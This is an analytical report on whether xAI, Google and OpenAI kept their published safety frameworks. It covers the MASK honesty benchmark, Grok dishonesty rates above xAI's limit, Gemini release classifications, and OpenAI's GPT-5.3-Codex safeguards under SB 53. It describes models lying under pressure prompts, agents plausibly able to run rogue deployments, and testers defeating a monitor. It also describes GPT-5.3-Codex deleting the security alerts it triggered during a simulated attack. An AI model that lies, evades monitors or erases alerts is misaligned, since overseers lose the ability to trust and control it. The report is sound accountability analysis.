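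| Whether a system card appeared, and when | Very little, if somebody saved a dated copy |
| Outside tests of the public model | Which version users get, and when it changes |
| Outside tests with special access | Access and timing, and sometimes approval of the published text |
| Test results in a system card | Which tests to run and which results to report |
| Statements about internal safeguards or internal use | Nearly all the information |

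The evidence in the upper rows is more secure, but the evidence that would answer the most serious questions tends to be in the lower rows. A release date can prove that a card was late, but not whether the safety tests in it were any good. The public model may also be a poor guide to the risks of a more capable model that the company uses only internally.

Outside tests need the most care, because the word "independent" covers several arrangements. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR labels each of its evaluations as either a partnership or done without company involvement. It tested the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 without company involvement, and GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 in partnerships. METR takes no payment for the work, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators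 in general depend on companies' goodwill for access, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use nonpublic information.

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. METR had reported the same conditions for the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In return, METR got access that ordinary users don't have, including to the model's unedited written reasoning. Readers know about the approval because METR disclosed it, but they can't know what the account would have contained without it. Apart from OpenAI's influence, the measurement was also shaky because METR's estimate of how long a software task the model could complete depended heavily on METR's own scoring choices.

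The arrangement was looser for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which of their nonpublic evidence METR disclosed, but by METR's account they had no editorial control. METR also stated that the companies had withheld no other information important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. One conclusion, given in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. Companies that cooperate can therefore still receive an unfavorable assessment, but the assessment covers only companies that agreed to take part.

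Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by how much the auditors have to take on trust. At the lowest of four levels, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system, run their own tests and accept the company's written statements about matters such as training. At the next level, they also rerun a sample of the company's tests to check that it carried them out as described, and confirm that the model they examined is the one the public gets. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing work at the lowest level and thought the top two were not yet feasible.

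System cards rank below outside tests in the table because the company both runs the tests and writes them up. Some cards mention outside evaluators without naming them, so readers cannot ask them what they found. An admission in a card that the model failed a test, or that the company skipped one, is still good evidence because it goes against the company's interest, but a claim that everything went well needs support from another source.

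### Treating the framework as a public statement

As in the Kerala case, we can compare a stated rule with a record of conduct that does not depend on the people who stated it. But the rule needs a different label here. A published framework is a public statement in the company's categories, and an outsider can establish its surface meaning by reading it. It becomes part of an emic account only when people at the company, when questioned, say what they understand by it.

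Harris was not consistent about where surface meaning belongs. In the 1976 article, he placed it in the message, as part of observable behaviour, and claimed nothing about anyone's thoughts. In the 1979 book, he described coding speech as one more way of studying mental life from outside. He assumed that surface meanings correspond somehow to what is in people's minds, since people do not usually say "sit down" when they mean "stand up". That assumption is fair for a mother talking to her son but less safe for a document with many authors. A sentence in such a document may be a compromise that two authors understood differently and a third disliked, so there may be no single thought for its surface meaning to match.

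The 1976 version therefore suits companies better. Under that version, a comparison between a framework and a release uses two etic records, one of what the company published and one of what it then did. These records are enough to establish that the company's conduct diverged from its framework. Establishing whether the people responsible were insincere, were confused, or had read their own rule as permitting the release requires asking them or finding a record of what they told each other at the time.

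## xAI's honesty limit and the release of Grok Code Fast 1

xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to build the Grok models, put a number in its safety framework in August 2025. It would accept the risk of deploying a model that lied less than half the time on MASK, a public test of honesty. About a week later it announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent. Both figures come from xAI's own documents, so this is an unusually easy promise to check. It is harder to say how much the broken limit mattered, because that depends on what MASK measures.

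### How MASK tells a lie from a mistake

MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argued that many supposed tests of honesty measured how much a model knew. A model that sincerely gives the wrong date for a battle is mistaken rather than dishonest, and a bigger model will make fewer such errors without being any more honest.

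The benchmark therefore tests the model on the same fact in different circumstances. First, a "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to say something false. In one example, given in the AI Lab Watch blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. Other prompts require the model to make up statistics or continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, according to a summary in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025).

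Ren and colleagues also ask the model neutral questions about the same fact, in separate conversations. They ask three times, and add two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. If the answers agree, they treat the shared answer as the model's belief. A second language model reads all the replies and works out what each one asserts.

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
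| No mammoths | No mammoths | Honest |
| No mammoths | Mammoths | Lie |
| Mammoths | Mammoths | Honest but inaccurate |
| No mammoths | Avoids the question | Evasive, not a lie |
| Inconsistent | Anything | No belief, not a lie |

The dishonesty rate is the number of lies divided by the number of examples. The benchmark's "honesty score" is 100 per cent minus that rate, so it overstates honesty by including evasions and cases where the model has no settled belief. According to AI Lab Watch's post, Grok 2, an older xAI model, lied in 63 per cent of cases and was plainly honest in only 14 per cent.

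The automated scoring is imperfect, and matched Ren and colleagues' hand labels for 150 examples 86.4 per cent of the time. A deeper problem is that the model may be acting. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses an example from MASK to argue that a model told to play a deceptive character may simply be following instructions in a fiction. The benchmark's designers tried to leave out obvious role-play and silly questions, but an item about mammoths remained. A high score does show that a model readily contradicts under pressure what it says when asked neutrally, but it is less certain that the model means to deceive anyone.

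A low score is not very reassuring either. The AI Lab Watch post argues that a model with hidden aims could behave honestly on such a test to gain its developer's trust. The post also considers a 50 per cent limit far too lenient. Of ten well-known models whose scores Ren and colleagues listed in early 2025, only Grok 2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have failed.

### A late framework with a clear limit

xAI had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework by February 2025. That month xAI put out a draft, which it expected to apply only to future models "not currently in development", and planned an update within three months. The update took six. In the meantime xAI released its flagship model, Grok 4, without a safety report, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. A model card for Grok 4 followed in August, along with the finished framework.

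The part of the Risk Management Framework about losing control of AI systems gives xAI's "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment" as "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" (xAI, 2025). In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, paraphrases this as a rule that a model lying more than 50 per cent of the time cannot be deployed. xAI didn't write "cannot", but the paraphrase is fair because a competent reader would expect a company not to deploy a model that fails its criterion for deployment.

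In a later passage in the framework, xAI wrote that the expected benefits of a particular "type of release" might outweigh the risks that a benchmark had identified. Its example was releasing a model with dangerous hacking abilities only to trusted parties, because it would help defenders more than attackers. The 50 per cent limit can therefore be read strictly, as a ceiling, or more loosely, as a default that xAI may override if it has a good enough reason.

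### The release at 71.9 per cent

xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1 on 28 August, eight days after the date on the framework. Some people had been using it for longer. In its launch post, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1* (2025), the company disclosed that it had quietly released the model the week before under the codename "sonic", so the model and the limit reached the public at about the same time. xAI swapped in several new versions during that period. The 71.9 per cent is for the final one.

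xAI reported the score in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) and acknowledged that it was higher than Grok 4's. The company suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because the training had taught the model to answer every request that didn't show clear intent to do something prohibited. xAI did not mention the limit in the card.

xAI wrote that it intended the model for coding and did not expect it to be widely used as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". Gallagher summarises this as a claim that the threshold did not apply to a coding model, but xAI's argument was slightly different: it said the risk was low. Even if xAI was right about the risk, the model still exceeded the limit.

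The framework gives little support to an exemption for coding models. The AI Lab Watch post points out that the limit has no condition about a model's purpose or capability. xAI also admitted in the card that Grok Code Fast 1 "can be used as a general-purpose chat model", and gave this as its reason for running most of the tests it had run on Grok 4. It tested the model's honesty for this reason, but then discounted the result because it thought few people would use the model for chat.

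The passage about benefits would have been a better defence, since a coding model is arguably a type of release. But xAI did not cite it in the card or name any benefits it had weighed against the score. It also sold access to developers and offered the model free for a limited time through popular tools such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor, rather than restricting it to trusted parties. If the passage covers that release, it is hard to identify any release that the limit would forbid.

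Gallagher also objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with coding agents, which can edit files and run commands. xAI advertised that the model could complete common programming tasks with "minimal oversight". A programmer who isn't watching has to rely on the agent's account of what it did, so honesty seems more important here than in an ordinary chat.

That is a good reply to xAI's argument, but the MASK score can't show that Grok Code Fast 1 misled programmers about their code. xAI ran the test without the software that lets the model work as an agent, and giving a tourist a false answer is very different from falsely claiming to have fixed a bug. The company later built a more relevant test, FalseClaimBench, which compares what an agent says it has done with the actual state of the files. It reported a result for Grok 4.5 in 2026, but the 2025 card has nothing comparable.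 xAI also argued that Grok Code Fast 1 was worse than Grok 4 at potentially dangerous tasks in biology, chemistry and hacking. That is a better reason to think the release was fairly safe, but the limit made no allowance for it either.

### One point under the limit

Grok 4.1 came out in November 2025. Gallagher writes that its "Thinking" version, which reasons before it answers, had "an honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold", but 49 per cent was its dishonesty rate. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) lists that rate as 0.49, with 0.46 for the version that answers directly and 0.43 for Grok 4. The error matters because an honesty rate of 49 per cent would mean a dishonesty rate of 51 per cent, which is over the limit.

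Grok 4.1 scored 49 per cent, which met xAI's criterion as written, but the model's underlying rate may still have been 50 per cent or higher. xAI describes the test as 1,000 questions, and with a sample of that size, chance alone can shift the score by about three percentage points either way. Mistakes by the automated judge add to the uncertainty. To be confident of staying under 50 per cent, a company would need a lower score or repeated runs.

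The score of 49 is also poor evidence that xAI trained the model to pass narrowly or chose a lucky run to report. Grok 4 had scored in the forties, so 49 was not unusual for a Grok model. A critic who reads 71.9 as contempt for the limit and 49 as gaming it resembles Harris's psychoanalyst, who saw a symptom in any arrival time. Several scores just below 50, or an unpublished run above it, would be more suspicious.

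The card gives more specific reasons for doubt. In it, xAI claimed that training the model to be honest had reduced its lying, yet both versions of Grok 4.1 lied more often than Grok 4. The claim may be true of some earlier version of Grok 4.1, but the card has no figures for one. From 1 to 14 November, before the card came out, xAI also gave preliminary versions to a growing share of its users. The card has no scores for those versions, though giving them to the public was surely deployment.

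Grok 4 Fast may be a second model released above the limit. Microsoft's catalogue page for the model, *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, lists a dishonesty rate of 0.47 with reasoning and 0.63 without it. Customers who ran the model without reasoning would have been using a system that exceeded the limit. xAI could argue that the limit applied only to the model in its recommended setting, and the framework does not specify whether each setting counts as a separate "system".

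### How the limit disappeared

xAI kept the limit when it rewrote its framework at the end of 2025 to comply with a new California law on AI transparency. The December version, in which xAI (2025) renamed the document the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, repeats the sentence about MASK word for word and keeps the passage about benefits. The limit now had some legal weight. By Gallagher's account, the law requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

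The next score was much better, but harder to interpret. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, reported 27 per cent on "a modified version" of MASK without describing the modification. The score covered only one of the model's two modes. In the other, several copies of the model work together, and xAI said that MASK's instructions interfered with those each copy needed. That explanation is reasonable, but the second mode still had no score to compare with the limit.

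Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, who considered evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that at xAI "no procedure connects threshold breaches to deployment decisions". They concluded that its thresholds were in effect not binding. The December framework did state a criterion for deployment and mentioned reviews of benchmark results before release, but xAI had not said who would stop a model that failed or what had to happen next. The release of Grok Code Fast 1 suggests that a failing score did not prevent deployment.

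Four weeks after the reviewers' cut-off date, xAI replaced the framework again. In the version that took effect on 30 June, xAI (2026) requires evaluations before public release and promises to release a model only if its risks are "determined to be acceptable". This partly answers the reviewers, because it ties release to testing more firmly than before. But xAI has removed the limit on dishonesty and now makes the final decision by judging the evidence as a whole, so a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent today would not contradict anything in the framework.

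Dropping the number may have been sensible, since MASK reveals little about the risk of losing control. xAI, which now trades as SpaceXAI, kept using the test. On 8 July it launched Grok 4.5, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described as a tool for coding and agentic work. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated six days later, reported a dishonesty rate of 0.67 per cent and called it a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reported a rate of 1.90 per cent for the next model.

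These rates come from a version called MASK-Rectified, which does not count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones. The change addresses the problem that Smith and colleagues described and may well be an improvement. But neither card gives a score under the original grading, so readers cannot tell how much of the fall from 49 per cent came from more honest models and how much from the new rule. Outsiders could find out by running the original public questions on the newer models.

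SpaceXAI also wrote in the Grok 4.6 card that the model scored below the June framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry. Readers could not check this claim because the framework does not give a figure for any such threshold.

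## Google's Gemini releases and the question of what counts as a new model

xAI's critics could compare a score with a number in its framework. Google's critics have had to argue about words. Google promises to assess the risks of each new frontier model, and to assess an updated one again if it has become much more capable, so a lot depends on how the company classifies what it ships. In March 2025 it gave the public a model it called experimental, and in February 2026 it released a much stronger system as an upgrade to a "mode". Each time, outsiders asked for a safety report and Google replied with a point about classification.

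### An experimental model that anyone could use

On 25 March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental free to everyone. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, describes it as arguably the most capable model any company had released. Google published nothing about safety testing that day. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card because it considered the release "experimental". Google still had not published one a week later, when Fortune (2025) reported on the delay.

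Google published a six-page model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called its safety information "meager". Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had gone back on its commitments, and promised a fuller technical report once the final version was widely available.

Google may have had a rule that experimental models don't need cards. *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index, lists none for the earlier Gemini 2.0 Pro, which according to a footnote "was released as an experimental model only". But that wording still describes the experimental model as released. In 2023, Google and other companies had promised the White House to report on significant new public releases. In ordinary English, a powerful model that anyone can use for free is a public release, even if it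 is also an experiment.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. They also complained that Google had mentioned outside testers without naming them or saying whether they included the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Their complaint about the late model card would have been stronger under the White House promise than under the Seoul commitments. At Seoul, the companies agreed to be open about how they carried out their frameworks but set no deadline for reporting on a particular model.

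### What Google promised about updates

A month after the letter, Google published a new version of its framework, which was still in force the following February. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) calls its capability thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". Google also sets an "alert threshold" for each level, a result meant to give warning before a model reaches it.

Google promises a risk assessment when it first deploys a new frontier model outside the company. It promises another for a later version that has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", because a large change may undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. It runs general tests of abilities such as coding and reasoning to detect such changes.

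This clause covers updates, so calling a release an update doesn't exempt it. But the clause commits Google only to carrying out the assessment, not to publishing the result. Readers could still reasonably expect publication, because Google DeepMind directs them on its frontier safety page to its safety reports for full results and to its model cards for summaries.

### The Deep Think upgrade

Deep Think makes a Gemini model reason at greater length before it answers. Google has classified it in more than one way. The version released in August 2025 had its own card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). By November, Deep Think was an optional setting of Gemini 3 Pro, described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). Google gave that version to safety testers before releasing it to subscribers, according to Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini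 3*.

On 12 February 2026 Google announced an update to Deep Think, its "specialized reasoning mode". Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* called the update a "major upgrade". Ultra subscribers got it that day, and Google offered access through its programming interface to selected researchers, engineers and businesses for the first time. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of solving unfamiliar logic puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

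Google published no new safety evaluation with the upgrade. When the Midas Project asked about this, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. According to Gallagher, the spokesperson added when asked again that Google had run further safety evaluations and that these showed the model was safe to launch. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

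Gallagher infers from this sequence that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along, and that users appear to have had an unannounced frontier model for seven days. Google's launch post, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, comes close to confirming this. It mentions the previous week's Deep Think update and introduces 3.1 Pro as the "upgraded core intelligence that makes those breakthroughs possible". Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 77.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 also supports the inference, because it shows that most of the improvement over Gemini 3 Pro was available in the new model itself. The inference is probably right, although the post does not state which model subscribers were using on 12 February. Gallagher goes too far in calling the model "entirely new", because 3.1 Pro was built from 3 Pro.

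The duty to reassess applies whether or not Deep Think was running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If it was, Google had deployed a stronger version of the model; if it was still running on 3 Pro, some other change had produced a very large gain in performance. The increase looks material by any ordinary standard in either case, and Google had advertised it. The spokesperson's first answer did not account for this increase, because an evaluation of the older system cannot show that a much stronger one needs no evaluation.

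Reusing an evaluation makes sense when the later model is weaker. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the company's tests of Gemini 3 Pro because Flash was less capable. Google also justifies not testing every version by citing what it calls a safety buffer. If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models built before the next regular round of tests will stay below the critical level. But Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, so the buffer could not cover a more capable successor in that area.

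If the spokesperson's second answer is true, Google may have kept its promise. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) offers some support, since it reports a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode". Google would have had trouble completing that evaluation in the week between the two releases, so it had probably done much of the testing before 12 February. However, the card does not date the tests, and during that week the public had only Google's word that it had run any.

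Google found that the model reached none of the critical levels, and that Deep Think mode did considerably worse at cyber tasks than the ordinary mode once the cost of running it was taken into account. The model averaged 1.27 on a set of AI research tasks, above Gemini 3 Pro's 1.04 but still below the alert threshold. In one task, it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. Google ran these tests itself and summarised them in a short table, and the card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more detail.

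The record therefore shows that Google's first public explanation was inadequate, and probably wrong as most people would have understood it, but it does not show that Google broke the clause on updates.

### Descent on Truk and at Google

The spokesperson may have meant something different by "model". A glossary added in April 2026 to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines two versions as one model if most of their underlying ability comes from "the same foundational training run". Under this definition, developers can add a great deal of ability in later stages of training and still have the same model. Google has not said that Gemini 3.1 Pro shares its foundational run with Gemini 3 Pro, but if it does, someone using this definition could sincerely say that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro.

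Fischer and Goodenough, two anthropologists who disagreed about households on Truk, had a similar problem. Fischer classified households by who was living with whom, and Goodenough by the islanders' principle of descent through women. Goodenough later explained the disagreement as one about how the islanders saw their choices, but Harris thought only Goodenough had used the islanders' categories.

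Goodenough's classification recorded how the islanders reckoned kinship but might not show a change in where they lived. Similarly, Google's definition shows engineers which systems are related, but two systems with the same ancestor can differ greatly in what they can do. Google partly makes up for this by testing new versions for changes in capability.

The comparison is imperfect because Goodenough questioned people on Truk, whereas nobody has published an interview with Google's staff about what they count as a new model. The glossary also appeared two months after the spokesperson's answer, and it shows only that the answer could have been sincere.

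Google also has more at stake in the label than an islander does when talking to an anthropologist. Harris noted that definitions of residence can have painful consequences when governments use them for taxes, conscription or welfare. The label "new model" now has legal consequences too. California's AI transparency law requires large developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, so a company that classifies a system as neither may not have to publish one.

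### Google's practice since then

The April framework also changed the rule for updates. Google previously said it reassessed more capable versions because the change might undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. That explanation is now a second condition, so a new version needs a full assessment only if it is materially more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine those reasons.

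The change is defensible because a model that has become much better at chess does not need another test for help with biological weapons. Google also added a procedure for checking new versions for changes in capability. But outsiders can often check whether performance rose, not what Google believes about it. Under the new wording, Google could concede that Deep Think's score had more than doubled and still maintain that no full assessment was due. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a reviewer at the research organisation GovAI welcomed the clearer process but found that the framework still relied on internal judgment, with little external accountability.

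Google's publishing has improved more clearly than its rules. It released both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro "in preview", and each has a model card dated to the month of its launch, so Google no longer delays a card because the model is unfinished. It also publishes cards for modest updates, including Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers the company's next major model, has more than 90 pages and includes sections on independent outside testing. The report that first accompanied Gemini 2.5 Pro had six pages, although a longer report does not guarantee good tests.

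Argon is also an example of a staged release. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that Google gave it to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026. Argon's model card is dated 13 October. The April framework lets Google skip the full assessment for low-risk deployments, such as releases to a few trusted testers, if the responsible people inside the company accept the remaining risk. A two-week gap between release and model card is easier to defend if only a few partners have the model during that time.

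### Recording performance and access

Google's terms are useful for running a product line. Customers can tell from "experimental" or "preview" that a model may change, from "mode" which setting to choose, and from a version number roughly how much has improved. Google also decides when to use each term. It had issued several updates to Gemini 2.5 as dated previews, as VentureBeat pointed out, before it gave the February 2026 update a new number.

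An observer who wants to know when a safety report is due can record two other things: whether measured performance has risen since the last system with a published evaluation, and whether a wider group of people can now use the system. Here are three of Google's releases recorded this way.

| Release | Google's term | Measured performance | Who gained access | Safety results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
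| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | Experimental | Arguably the best of any released model | Anyone, free | About three weeks later |
| Deep Think, 12 February 2026 | Upgrade to a mode | 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro | Ultra subscribers and selected outside users | Seven days later, if it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 | Preview | 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 | Developers, businesses and consumers | Same day |

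Recorded this way, the Deep Think upgrade needed a published evaluation on 12 February, whatever model it ran on. Gemini 3 Flash would have needed only a reference to the tests of the stronger model in its family. The observer could record access on a simple scale, from company staff to named partners, paying customers and the general public.

The performance measure is harder to get right. ARC-AGI-2 consists of logic puzzles, so a jump in score is a reason to run safety tests for risks such as biological weapons, but it cannot predict their results. The observer also has to choose the benchmarks and decide how large a rise counts, preferably before seeing the scores, because a threshold chosen afterwards could be set to fault or excuse any developer. Pike would have pointed out that these are still one community's categories, but here they are close to Google's own, because Google uses general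 benchmarks to decide whether an updated model needs another assessment.

Google's index shows the date Google last updated each card, which may be later than the date it first published the card. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced another model on 28 October as Google's strongest. Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). A copy of the index whose newest entry is from 5 November has no card for Carbon. An observer would need a copy saved on 10 November to find out whether a card appeared with the wider release.

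## OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and the dispute over what its framework required

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused the company of skipping a safeguard that its Preparedness Framework required for such a model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had never intended the safeguard to apply in a case like this. The meaning of that wording, one line in a table, was now a legal question, because California has required large AI developers to follow their own frameworks since January 2026. No law had required xAI to keep to its honesty limit when it broke it in August 2025.

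### What SB 53 requires

The California law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI legislation, such a developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or similar crime, or a model evading control.

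The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the risks of using models inside the company. The law lets the developer decide the content, including how high to set its thresholds. The developer can also change them later if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under the framework and their results. It can include this summary in a system card.

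California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to follow its framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance. The law excuses a misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. A company that sincerely misread its own rule might therefore have a defence against a claim of misleading the public but still be liable for breaking the rule.

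SB 53 in effect makes the surface meaning of a framework enforceable. Before 2026, readers who thought a company had broken its framework could only complain. Now the attorney general can ask a court to decide what the published words require, even if the company's staff understood them differently. The law has no rule for interpreting an unclear framework. Courts often read an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it, but it is uncertain whether they would do the same with a safety framework.

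OpenAI has since argued for stronger rules. In August 2026 it said that the law should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

### A line in the cybersecurity table

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks dangerous abilities in three areas and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. A table gives the test for each threshold, the harm that could result from reaching it and the safeguards. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, one line in the table requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" and refers readers to Appendix C.2 for details.

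A misaligned model is one that acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging their work. Internal deployment means use by the company's own employees. The line concerns what the model might do inside OpenAI's systems, whereas most safeguards that customers notice are meant to stop people from misusing it. In outline, OpenAI's table has these entries for High.

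| Part of the table | Entry for High in cybersecurity |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model removes obstacles to large-scale hacking, by automating whole attacks or by finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities |
| Associated risk | More frequent attacks by criminals and others. Also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that escapes OpenAI's controls could undermine its handling of every other risk |
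| Safeguards | Security controls; protection against misuse, for external release; protection against misalignment, for large-scale internal use |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached High, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity benchmarks. On one, it completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex.

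OpenAI took considerable care over misuse. Fortune (2026) reported that the company gave the model to paying ChatGPT users but held back full API access, and put the riskiest uses behind extra safeguards, including a programme for vetted security professionals. OpenAI also built an automated monitor for dangerous conversations. Testers spent 3,526 hours trying to defeat the monitor and found six methods that worked on every example they tried.

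OpenAI had less to report on misalignment. For five months it had been monitoring how its own staff used models such as GPT-5.3-Codex, but the monitor reviewed actions only after the model had taken them. OpenAI conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, in which the company is supposed to justify its protections. Outsiders would have struggled to establish that the monitoring was inadequate, since the framework lists after-the-fact monitoring as an example of a possible safeguard.

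In a note in the same part of the card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and "could give the impression" that a High cybersecurity rating always required these safeguards for internal deployment. OpenAI said its "intended meaning" was that a model needed them only if it also had long-range autonomy, and promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

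### Testing the two readings

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project claimed OpenAI had broken its framework, and therefore SB 53. It added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the same conclusion.

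The layout of the table favours the critics. OpenAI put the test for High in one column and the safeguards in another, and neither mentions autonomy. The only condition the table attaches to this safeguard for a High model is that the internal use be large-scale.

Appendix C.2, which the line cites, also supports them. It lists five claims OpenAI could use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. One is that the model cannot act autonomously, and as evidence OpenAI suggests a test of long-range autonomy that the model fails. Showing a lack of autonomy was thus a way to satisfy the requirement. OpenAI would have had little reason to include this claim for cybersecurity if models without autonomy were already exempt.

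OpenAI's reading has some support too. The framework calls the safeguards "risk-specific", and the only risk in the cybersecurity entry that involves a misaligned model depends on long-range autonomy. OpenAI also promises to work out how harm could plausibly occur in a given deployment before choosing safeguards. If the harm requires autonomy and the model has none, the safeguard has no harm to prevent. The words "in conjunction with" had been in the framework since April 2025, so OpenAI did not add them to excuse this release.

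A second table, on risks that OpenAI was still researching, gives less support to either side. Its entry for long-range autonomy requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any tracked area. The entry connects the safeguards to autonomy, as OpenAI does. But it applies to biology as well as cybersecurity, and in the main table only the cybersecurity entry has an extra line about misalignment. That line would add much more if it applied to models without proven autonomy.

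Overall, the critics have the better reading. OpenAI nearly conceded that theirs was the surface meaning when it wrote that the wording could give the impression they described. On that reading, the company's conduct diverged from its framework if its internal use was large-scale. OpenAI neither defined "large-scale" nor published the number of staff using the model, but it described its monitor as a large-scale system covering all internal use of Codex with standard software, which suggests that use was widespread.

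### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

Under OpenAI's reading, the missing safeguards were acceptable only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to complete something like a cyberattack. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had no robust test for this ability and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests models on command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy on these tests, and that OpenAI's experts agreed, including its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders who review releases.

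OpenAI's card contains mixed evidence on the model's long-horizon autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one of them, the model set off security alarms, found a key that the testers had left exposed by mistake, and used it to delete the alerts before finishing the task. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on hard cybersecurity problems after tens of hours of work. But when the security company Irregular gave the model a benchmark that required planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, the model solved none of the challenges.

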